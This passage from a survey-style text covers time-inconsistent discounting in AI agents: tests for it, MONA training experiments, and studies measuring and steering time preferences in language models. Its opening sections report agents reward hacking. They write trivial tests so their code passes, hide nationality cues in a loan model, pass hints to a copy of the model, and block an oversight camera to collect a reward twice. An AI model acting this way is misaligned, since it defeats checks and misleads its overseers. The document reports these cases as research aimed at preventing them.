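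Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well while its code did badly on separate tests. MONA led to lower measured rewards but better code. The result held over ten runs per method, although the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

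In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and used the tone to make its decision. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced this model's score, but had little effect on the model trained with MONA. A second model penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty may not explain why the hints were hidden, because the loan model still hid them when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign.

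The third setting was a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. Agents with short horizons sometimes failed at the task, those with intermediate horizons completed it as intended, and those with long horizons blocked the camera. Agents needed longer horizons to succeed when the approval was less accurate.

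These intermediate horizons may bring back inconsistency. An agent with γ = 0 is consistent, but a longer window has the same moving cut-off that made Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent postpone its reward for ever. MONA's version adds the overseer's approval at the end of the window, and the moving cut-off does no harm if this approval matches the value of everything after the window. Farquhar and colleagues do not analyse time consistency, but they say the effects of a longer window are hard to predict.

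The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to pass hints about nationality to that copy. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user. It may also reduce performance, because an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer does not recognize as good. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, not for today's systems.

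*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA in the grid world with an overseer that is itself a trained program. In the original experiment's released data, agents blocked the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer also never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this result does not yet show that a learned overseer is safe.

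## How to detect inconsistent valuation in an agent

An agent's score does not reveal whether it values rewards consistently. A short-sighted agent and a procrastinating one can make the same choices and earn the same reward, while a sophisticated agent may score well by planning around its later choices. A tester therefore has to find out how the agent's choices change with distance from the rewards, whether it carries out its plans, or which discount function would explain its behaviour. Researchers have four tests for this, but only one tests consistency directly, by asking the agent at different times to choose between rewards on the same two dates.

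### Adding the same delay to both rewards

The tester offers the agent a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then repeats the offer with the same delay added to both. In a simulated world, the tester can build a fork with a reward at the end of each path, then lengthen both paths by the same number of steps. If the agent takes the smaller reward when the paths are short and the larger one when they are long, it shows the same reversal as Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons.

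One pair of rewards can easily miss a change in the agent's weights, as $100 and $110 did for the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.05 per day. It is more informative to find the smallest later sum for which the agent will wait. If the $100 is D days away and the later sum comes one day after it, this is

100 · d(D)/d(D + 1).

An exponential agent demands 100/γ dollars in place of $100, however far away the $100 is. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.05 demands $105 when the $100 is immediate but only $102 when it is 30 days away, so this measure detects its inconsistency.

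Strictly speaking, the test detects a lack of stationarity, which implies inconsistency only if the agent also applies the same weights whatever the date. A program with fixed parameters, no memory and no clock among its inputs does so by construction, because it has to treat identical choices identically whenever they occur. For such a program, the test is nearly as good as a direct one.

In people, this test and the direct one can disagree, and they often did when Halevy gave both to his students. In the first wave of his main experiment, 58% of the students passed both tests or failed both, compared with about half expected by chance. Agreement rose to 70% in the second wave, whose members had seen classmates receive their money, and was 75% in the later version of the experiment.

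An agent that faces an unknown risk of losing the reward will also fail this test, although it keeps to its plans.

Noisy choices can make an agent with consistent values look inconsistent. In a common model of noisy choice, an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(αV), where V is the option's discounted value and a higher α means less noise. Suppose an agent that discounts exponentially, with γ = 0.7 and α = 2, chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 13 one step later. When the 10 is immediate, the values are 10 and 9.1, and the agent picks the 13 in 14% of trials. With ten more steps of delay, the values shrink to about 0.28 and 0.26, and the agent picks the 13 in 49% of trials. This looks like a large shift towards patience, although the agent values the 10 more in both cases.

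Two checks can reveal this kind of noise. The first is whether the agent chooses the 13 most of the time, since noise can bring it close to an even split but cannot make it prefer the 13. The second is to make the later reward large enough that the agent prefers it even when the 10 is immediate. Noise then makes the agent choose the later reward less often as both rewards move further away. With 16 instead of 13, the agent picks the later reward in 92% of trials when the 10 is immediate, but in only 52% when both are ten steps further away. A hyperbolic agent without noise would not become less patient with distance in this way.

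### Asking again about the same dates

For a direct test, the tester offers two rewards with fixed dates, records the choice, and repeats the question when the earlier date is near. The answers must have consequences, which complicates the test. Halevy considered three ways of paying his students. If he paid for both answers, a student could balance them by taking the later sum in one and the earlier sum in the other. If he paid only for the final answer without warning students that they would choose again, the surprise might damage their trust. If a coin toss decided which answer counted, students could hedge by giving the same answer twice, and look more consistent than they were. Halevy used the coin toss in his main experiment and hid the students' first answers from them. In the second version, he paid only for the final answer. There, 42% of students were consistent, compared with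 48% in the main experiment, so hedging probably does not explain much of the consistency.

Programs are easier to test. The tester can turn off learning, restore the program to a saved state with no memory of its earlier answer, and change only the time. The tester can put an agent that cannot answer questions in two versions of the same environment. In one it must commit early, an option Rachlin and Green's pigeons also had, and in the other it chooses only when the smaller reward is available. The agent that averages estimates for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 would commit to a reward of 13 over a reward of 10 when the 10 is two steps away, but would take the 10 if it could choose on reaching it.

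New information is the main source of false alarms. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about half the participants chose a healthy snack for the following week, but only about 20% did when the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people could also switch like this. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack on the day, by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of having overeaten and strongly preferring the healthy one, by 5 units. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units on average, so everyone chooses it. On the day, four out of five people switch to the unhealthy snack, even though both choices were the best ones given what they knew at the time.

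The same argument covers almost any rate of switching. If a share p of agents switch and gain 1 unit each, their first choice was still right on average if each of the other agents would lose more than p/(1 − p) units by switching. Even a 99% switching rate is compatible with consistency if each of the remaining 1% would lose more than 99 units. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky consider *single-peaked* preferences, where each person has a favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it. They prove that choices made under such preferences rule out consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one.

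Estimates of how inconsistent someone is depend just as heavily on assumptions about information. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to divide some work equally between two dates, but on the first date does only 45% of it on average. Under the usual assumptions about how the person learns the cost of working on each date, the estimated quasi-hyperbolic factor σ is 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how steeply costs rise with effort. Other plausible assumptions fit the same data exactly and give values from 0.15, an extreme preference for the present, to 8.17, an extreme preference for the future.

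The tester can solve this problem by asking people how much they would pay for the healthy snack in a currency whose worth to them does not change between the two questions, such as money in the distant future. Consistent people would pay 0.2 units a week ahead. On the day, one in five of them would pay 5 units and the rest would want 1 unit as compensation, which again averages 0.2. A change in the average would be evidence of inconsistency. With a program, the tester can often avoid the problem, because a program that already has an exact model of its environment gets no new information about it between the two questions.

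### Comparing the agent's plan with what it does

If an agent makes explicit plans, the tester can record each plan and check the next action against it. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment of this kind, which produced the "eternally procrastinating" program. The program had an exact model of its environment and chose actions by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and spends most of the computation on the promising ones.

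At each step, the program could take an immediate reward of 4 or move along a path that gave nothing for five moves and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 cycles, a program that always took the 4 collected 792, while one that always moved along the path collected 33,000.

Lamont and colleagues read the program's plan from its search tree by following the highest-valued action at each point. They compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, because the search's ten-step limit makes the last steps of a plan unreliable. This avoids false alarms but can miss an agent that gradually drifts from its original plan.

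None of the exponential agents took an inconsistent action. Those with γ up to 0.4 were short-sighted and always took the reward of 4, while those with γ of 0.6 or more were far-sighted and repeatedly collected the 1,000. The agent with γ = 0.5 alternated between the two. Since its actions were still consistent, it must have planned each change one step ahead.

Among the hyperbolic agents, with κ from 1 to 3, only the procrastinator with κ = 1.8 was inconsistent. It always planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then make the six moves to the reward of 1,000, but all 200 of its actions broke its latest plan. It collected 792, the same as a short-sighted agent. Agents with a smaller κ also took the 4 every time, but they had planned to, while those with a larger κ went straight for the 1,000.

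These results do not fit the discount functions printed in the paper. The table shows the value of three plans under those functions, with an immediate reward at full weight. It includes only the first 1,000, and the last plan covers the ten steps visible to the program.

| Setting | Start now | Take the 4 once, then start | Take the 4 every time | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 166.7 | 146.9 | 11.7 | took the 4 every time |
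| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | 100 | 88.7 | 8.9 | planned to start at the next step |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 3 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 7.2 | started now |
| Exponential, γ = 0.4 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 6.7 | took the 4 every time |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 31.3 | 19.6 | 8.0 | alternated |

At κ = 1.8, starting at once is worth 100 and waiting a step is worth 88.7, so an exact planner would not postpone. In this environment, an exact naive planner would procrastinate only if κ were above about 8. Raising κ should also make the agent less patient, but it made the program more patient. The exponential agents should have switched to the far-sighted course near γ = 0.36. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 to search errors when two courses have nearly equal values, but by their formula one course is worth about four times as much as the other.

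The power-discounting agent has a similar problem. It took the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally went for the 1,000 every time, collecting 15,412 without an inconsistent action. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to a growing horizon. But with their weights of t^(−1.01), the 1,000 is worth about 164 at the first step, and taking the 4 for the seven steps this agent could see is worth about 10, so it should have been far-sighted from the beginning. The experiment shows how to run the test and what procrastination looks like in the record of an agent's plans, but it is not reliable evidence about which discount functions cause procrastination, or at what settings.

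Comparing plans with actions detects only naive agents. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example that shows why. An agent can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1 or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise, at a cost of 16, and enjoy a benefit of 30 one step later, or it can go home after all. The agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1. At the start, buying and exercising is worth

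−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

but once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The naive agent buys the membership and goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees this and goes home immediately, and the precommitted agent (Skalse and Abate say "resolute") buys and exercises. All three have the same inconsistent weights, yet only the naive agent departs from its plan. An exponential agent would behave like the precommitted one if γ was above about 0.59, and like the sophisticated one if it was lower.

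The test also requires a plan that guides the agent's choices. A tree-search program computes its plan and its next action together, so the recorded plan is the one it acts on. A program that only stores a value for each action has no plan to record. Language models can write plans, but they produce the plan and the later action separately, and the action may not follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" and uses a separate program to check whether an agent's actions keep to the structure of its stated plan. Such a gap could come from forgetting, unexpected results or a plan that was never workable, so it is weak evidence of discounting unless the mismatches consistently favour earlier rewards.

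In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked participants for a plan and tracked over several dates whether they followed it. Many reversed their choices, and many wanted to keep their options open. Casari and Dragone conclude that something other than impatience and present bias also affects such choices.

### Inferring the discount function from behaviour

When nobody can question the agent or read its plans, the tester can look for the discount function that best explains its actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* similarly uses an agent's actions to infer the rewards it seems to pursue. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best action apart from random errors, so they may treat a temptation as a preference if the agent is inconsistent.

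Evans and colleagues test a wider range of candidate agents against an observed path through a small grid world. Candidates differ in their utilities for the restaurants there, their beliefs about which are open, their discount rate k and their noise level α. Each candidate is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent a doughnut shop that is tempting but unsatisfying. All values within set limits are equally likely under the prior. The program multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that it would take the observed path, then scales the products to add up to 1. This gives the probability of each candidate given the path.

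In this model, there are two likely explanations for why Alice sets out for the vegetarian café but ends up in the doughnut shop. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut shop. If there is a closed noodle shop in the area, another possible explanation for Beth's detour to the café is that she wanted noodles and believed the noodle shop was open.

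The method is most useful when an agent's most frequent choice is not the one it values most. Over three meals, one agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. Under a model without time inconsistency, the agent appeared to prefer doughnuts, and the café visit counted as an error. The full model, which includes time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. That probability rose when very noisy choices were assumed to be less likely.

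Evans and colleagues had no agents with known preferences to test the model on, so they compared its inferences with people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three meals, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this does not show that most people would agree with the model. In another experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path and knew that the diner had visited the café before and had accurate information. They rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who saw the paths without this background, mentioned mistaken beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. One or two paths seldom give strong evidence of inconsistency, because that explanation requires the utilities to lie in a narrow range.

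Schultheis and colleagues instead assume that the rewards are known and the discount function is unknown. They record when the agent switches from one action to another, because both actions must be equally valuable to the agent at that moment. They then fit the generalised hyperbola from the model of unknown risk by searching for the parameters α₀ and β₀ that make the two values as close as possible at every recorded switch.

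The method was tested on simulated agents in two tasks. In one, the agent chose between spending its income and investing it at a varying interest rate. In the other, it moved along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large, distant reward on the other. With random errors added to the recorded times, the best-fitting parameters were still close to the true ones in both tasks. Because the method used the same model that generated the data, these results confirm that the calculation works, but not that people or trained programs fit the model.

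The inferred curve is not enough to tell whether the agent is consistent. The simulated investor spends its income at first and starts investing later, which Schultheis and colleagues call a preference reversal. But the investor is updating its estimate of an unknown risk, so it planned from the start to switch if it survived. An agent that applied the same curve afresh at every moment would be inconsistent, yet it would have no reason to switch if its balance and the interest rate stayed the same.

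### How much behaviour can reveal

More data would not solve all of these problems. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer cannot work out an agent's rewards even if the observer knows the agent's discount function and type and sees the exact probability of every action in every state. In their model, the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so a change in the rewards that raises all of those values equally leaves the agent's behaviour the same. They show that for naive and sophisticated agents such changes always exist in tasks that must end, and that these are the only changes the observer cannot detect.

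In the gym example, the naive agent values buying a membership at 1 more than going home, but once it has the membership, it values exercising at 1 less than going home. A second agent might gain 1 from buying a membership, lose 1 by exercising, and get no benefit afterwards. Its differences in value between the options match the naive agent's in both states, so it buys and then goes home with the same probabilities.

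| | Buy | Exercise | Benefit afterwards | Best plan with exponential γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | −1 | −16 | 30 | buy and exercise |
| Second agent | 1 | −1 | 0 | buy and go home |

A program that tried to give the first agent what a consistent agent with its rewards would want should help it exercise, but the same help would be a nuisance to the second agent. The second agent would also behave the same way whether it discounted hyperbolically or exponentially, so an observer cannot tell from these choices whether an agent is inconsistent or is consistent and simply likes buying memberships.

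The same problem arises with any agent that follows a stationary policy and has some chance of taking each action. A completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0) with suitable rewards could behave the same way, because its values are just its immediate rewards. To infer inconsistency, an observer must know something about the rewards or see the agent in more than one environment.

Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is widespread. In nearly every environment that must end, if two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, knowing how an agent acts under one is not enough to predict how it should act under the other. If the functions agree about the first step but differ later, the same is true in some environments. These results are purely mathematical. They describe what could go wrong for an observer with no other information, and do not measure how often a real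 inference method with sensible assumptions about rewards would be wrong.

Changing the environment can remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for exponential agents with a similar kind of noisy choice, an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors. The proof does not cover hyperbolic agents, but a second environment could also help in the gym example. Suppose the membership came with a contract that forced the buyer to exercise. The first agent would still value buying at 1, but the second would value it at only 0.1 if it discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9, so it would buy less often than before.

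Economists have reached a similar conclusion about the choices people actually make, as opposed to those they would have made in other circumstances. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that it is very difficult to work out what an inconsistent model predicts from actual choices alone, even for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. This becomes manageable in a more general model when the observer sees the agent choose in several different situations.

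### Common false positives

Four things can make a consistent agent look inconsistent, and each calls for its own check.

| False positive | What the tester sees | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner noise | Choices shift towards an even split with distance, or the action differs from a plan that was nearly tied with another | Repeat each choice many times, search more thoroughly, and see whether the preferred option really changes |
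| New information | The agent changes its choice when the dates come closer | Keep the agent's information fixed, or measure its choices in a unit of stable value |
| Hidden state | The agent acts differently in situations that look the same to the tester | Record everything that affects the agent's rewards, or restore the agent and its environment to a saved state |
| Updated risk | The agent is more patient about distant rewards than near ones | Ask again about the same dates after the agent has survived the wait |

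Hidden state makes inconsistency especially hard to detect when the only evidence is how long an agent delays a task. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who can do a task on any day before a deadline. The net benefit of doing it varies randomly from day to day, and only the person can see it. Heidhues and Strack prove that someone who has not yet done the task becomes more likely to do it as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person is inconsistent. For any record that fits this pattern, and any degree of present bias, some distribution of daily net benefits would explain the record exactly.

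A person who does not discount at all can look like a procrastinator. Suppose the person has three days to do a task, and the net benefit of doing it on each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On the last day the person always does it, for an average benefit of 0.5. On the second day they therefore act only if the benefit is above 0.5. Waiting on the first day yields 0.625 on average, so they act then only if the benefit is above 0.625. If the task is not yet done, the chance of doing it rises from 37.5% on the first day to 50% on the second and 100% on the third, and almost a third of such people leave it until the last day. An observer who could see the daily benefits could tell that they were waiting for a good day, because a naive procrastinator would also let good days pass.

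## Time preferences measured in language models

Testers can ask a language model whether it would take one sum now or a larger sum later. Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have put such questions to dozens of models. Most of these experiments record a single choice at one moment, so they can show how a model weighs delay but not whether it abandons a plan as time passes.

### Discount curves fitted to choices about money

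Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay of n months, they estimated M(n), the multiple of $1,000 at which the model would choose the two options equally often. The model's discount function is 1/M(n), because a model that needs twice as much money to wait n months gives money at that delay half the weight of immediate money.

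They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's results. The hyperbola closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the exponential fitted them poorly. Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, tended to fit the hyperbola better and the exponential worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so this trend holds only for models with orderly choices.

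Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve does not support this conclusion, because a hyperbola can be steep or shallow. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per month gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 0.08, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55.

A hyperbolic curve can also come from simple interest. Suppose a model's answers add $10 for each month that a $1,000 payment is delayed. After n months the required payment is 1,000 × (1 + 0.01n) dollars, so the measured discount function is 1/(1 + 0.01n), an exact hyperbola with κ = 0.01 per month. An exponential curve would require compound interest, which is harder to calculate.

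Whether such a model would reverse its preferences depends on how it compares two delayed sums. Suppose it must choose between $1,000 in 48 months and a larger sum in 60 months. According to the fitted hyperbola, $1,081 would be enough for it to choose the later sum, since 1.60/1.48 = 1.081. But if the model applies simple interest to the 12 months between the two dates, the later sum must be $1,120, the same as for a 12-month wait starting today. In that case it will never reverse a preference, although its choices among three options can be circular. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two discounting rules, because every question included the option of $1,000 now.

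### Asking the reversal question directly

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 16 questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. The question about time offered a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and another between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, following an example in a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue. They collected 100 responses from each model and counted a response as human-like if it showed a preference reversal.

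| Model | Consistent responses | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

These were the largest current models from four companies when the study began, but all are now several generations old. The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Bini and colleagues treat each response as a separate participant. A hundred nearly identical answers from one model to one prompt are closer to one participant answering 100 times.

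Even so, this experiment comes closer to testing time consistency than a fitted curve does, because a language model with fixed parameters and no record of earlier conversations is time-invariant. If it plans to wait for the $110 but would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, it will abandon the plan once the $100 is available immediately. However, both choices appeared in a single prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second, even though the prompt told the model to treat them as separate.

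The reversals are also hard to explain by hyperbolic discounting alone. To take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, a hyperbolic discounter needs a κ above 0.1 per day. That is extremely impatient, since a discounter with κ = 0.1 would also take $1,000 now over $3,900 in 30 days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical human value of about 0.013 per day. At that rate, tomorrow's $110 is worth $108.59 now, so a typical person who discounted hyperbolically would wait and not reverse.

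A model could reverse on this pair without such steep discounting if it discounted quasi-hyperbolically, with σ below about 0.91. It could also reverse because it had learned the example, which is common in writing about time preference. Changing the amounts would help separate these explanations. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.005 per day would reverse only if the later sum were between $100.43 and $100.50, while a model that had learned the pattern might reverse over a much wider range.

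Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' biases by starting some prompts with a sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers to the six preference questions by an average of 4.3 percentage points across all twelve models. Asking the model to answer as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points.

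Expected utility is a rule for choosing under risk, and a hyperbolic discounter choosing between two certain payments can satisfy it at every moment. The instruction therefore gives a model little reason to answer the time question differently. Bini and colleagues tested two longer corrections, but only on three questions about risk. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no benefit, and a summary of known human biases, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

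### Why the results conflict

Other experiments found much weaker discounting, or none. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from Qwen3, an openly available family made by Alibaba. The models wrote out their reasoning before they chose between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later sum. Tak and colleagues fitted the probability of choosing the later sum as

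P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁·d + b₂·r))),

where d is the delay between the two payments and r is the extra money for waiting, as a fraction of the sooner sum. An agent that dislikes waiting has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so it needs a larger premium for a longer delay. Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), needed a *smaller* premium for a longer delay. No discount function that falls with delay would produce this. Qwen3-8B, about twice the size, showed the expected pattern, though it discounted only weakly over short delays.

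The formula contains only the delay between the payments, so its output stays the same when both dates move further away by the same amount. The fit therefore cannot reveal a preference reversal, even if the underlying choices contain one.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models' discount rates were below 0.005 per day, between a third and an eighth of the human rate. A reward loses half its value after 77 days at the human rate, compared with about 230 to 620 days at the models' rates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards immediate rewards but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

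Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked Qwen3-32B for advice on choosing between a sum now and another sum later, with delays from an hour to ten years. Without intervention, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average across the delays, before the model recommended waiting.

| Experiment | Models | Choice | Result |
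|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o and others with orderly choices | $1,000 now or another sum in 1 to 60 months | Hyperbola fits better in models with higher exam scores |
| Bini and colleagues | Four large models from 2023 and 2024 | $100 or $110 a day later, now and in 30 days | Three reverse, one does not |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | Sooner or later sum, various delays | Smaller model needs less to wait longer; larger model needs more |
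| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Small models, with and without written reasoning | 27 standard choices | Discounting several times weaker than in people |
| Mráz and Shenk | Qwen3-32B, without written reasoning | Advice on a sum now or later | Later sum must be 2.67 times as large on average |

Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the models, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus always gave opposite answers to the same question under the same conditions. The cause is harder to identify for the small Qwen3 models, because Tak et al. and Rios-Sialer et al. used different questions, scoring methods and versions of the 4-billion-parameter model.

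Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent curves, which would presumably have ruled out Qwen3-4B. Their finding of a trend towards hyperbolic discounting and Tak and colleagues' finding of disorderly choices may both be correct, because they describe different groups of models.

GPT-4's consistent answers would not conflict with GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve even if the two were the same model. A hyperbolic discounter that demands $1,100 in a month to give up $1,000 now is still patient enough to choose the $110 both times.

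Small changes in a prompt's wording seem to have little effect on a model's time preferences, but instructions about what to prioritize can change them. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured how models released between May 2024 and November 2025 trade off patience against impatience, and found that varying the prompt across 36 versions had little effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that encouraged a focus on the future with prompts that encouraged a focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented.

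Fish and colleagues give each model two scores that help distinguish preferences from noise. A *reliability* score measures how coherent its choices are. A *competency* score measures how well it does when the same task has a single stated goal. For money over time, this could mean giving the model an interest rate and asking which payment is worth more. If a model fails that task, its choices without a stated goal are weak evidence of its preferences. Most of the recently released models scored highly on both measures, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones. This makes it less likely that their answers are random, but a hyperbolic discounter could also score perfectly on both.

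### Advice, risk and imitation

Asking a model to choose between sums of money at different times may not measure what the model itself values. In Mráz and Shenk's prompt, a user describes an offer and asks, "What should I choose?" The model's answer is advice, which should depend on the user's situation. The model might recommend immediate cash over a larger sum in ten years because of inflation or because the person making the offer may not pay. If it does not know how large the risk of nonpayment is, its recommendations can show hyperbolic discounting even though the resulting plans are consistent, as in Sozou's model.

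In their standard prompt, Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world and ask the model which one it would prefer, rather than asking it for advice. But it's unclear what receiving $1,000 would mean to a program that cannot spend it. The model may predict a person's answer, or give the answer it would recommend to a person.

The role given in the prompt also affects the models' choices. Mazyaki and colleagues found that the models only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also made future-oriented choices when deciding for themselves as AI systems. A discount rate measured in one role may therefore not predict how the model would choose in another.

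Imitation is another explanation. Language models learn from text in which people often describe themselves as impatient and discuss hyperbolic discounting. A more capable model may reproduce these patterns more accurately, which would explain why the hyperbola fits better as exam scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models in general become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text.

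They nevertheless argue that models do more than repeat opinions, because a single ranking of outcomes predicts a large model's choices well across hundreds of comparisons. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This is good evidence of an orderly ranking, but people's choices are also fairly orderly, so a model that imitated people well would show the same pattern. The ranking predicted answers less well outside the forced-choice format, since even the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time when they answered open questions in their own words.

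Even if the pattern comes from imitation, it could affect what a model does. A program that imitates an impatient person while managing someone's savings would still lose the money. Whether the pattern is imitated or built in matters mainly for predicting when it will recur. A built-in discount function should affect choices about unfamiliar rewards, such as processing time or points in a new game, while an imitated pattern might appear only where human writing shows people being impatient.

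### Finding time preference inside a model

Some researchers have looked for time preference in a language model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each of the model's layers updates for every piece of text. A *probe* is a simple formula trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether an answer concerns the near or the distant future.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning. Their best probe, at layer 26, separated short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy. This result shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

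*Activation patching* tests which parts of the model affect its choice. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the choice changes. Patching, probing and two methods that estimate the same effects with less computation all pointed to layers 17 to 35. The largest effect came from the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between parts of the text.

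The activations in this region represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The model's choice between the short-term and long-term options was hard to read from the activations at the end of the user's message, but it became clear over the next few tokens, which mark the change from the user's turn to the model's. So the model's preference seems to form just before it begins to answer.

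Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also read from the same region, with about 95% accuracy, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been up to that point, so the region is not dedicated to time preference. These experiments locate the preference but don't show whether the model discounts consistently, because consistent and inconsistent discounters both need to represent how far away a reward is.

Mráz and Shenk found a similar signal in the larger Qwen3-32B. They used 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in the next 30 days and where it wants to be in ten years. They averaged the model's activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one. The result is a *direction*, a list of numbers that points from short-term towards long-term answers. It correctly classified 96% of answers to new questions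 of the same kind, and 77% of answers that did not mention time explicitly.

Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, which may explain the lower figure. When a system fails, for example, the short-term answer is to contain the damage and the long-term answer is to redesign the system. The direction may therefore represent a broader style of answer that includes time preference.

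### Steering the preference and its cost

To *steer* a model, the researcher adds a multiple of such a direction to its activations while it writes its answer:

new activations = old activations + α · (direction of length 1).

A positive α pushes the model towards long-term answers and a negative α towards short-term ones. The model's parameters do not change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the direction.

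Mráz and Shenk tested this on their money questions, which they had not used to find the direction. For each setting, the model answered 768 questions, covering 12 delays, eight ratios between the two sums and eight payment sizes. The results at layer 40 were as follows.

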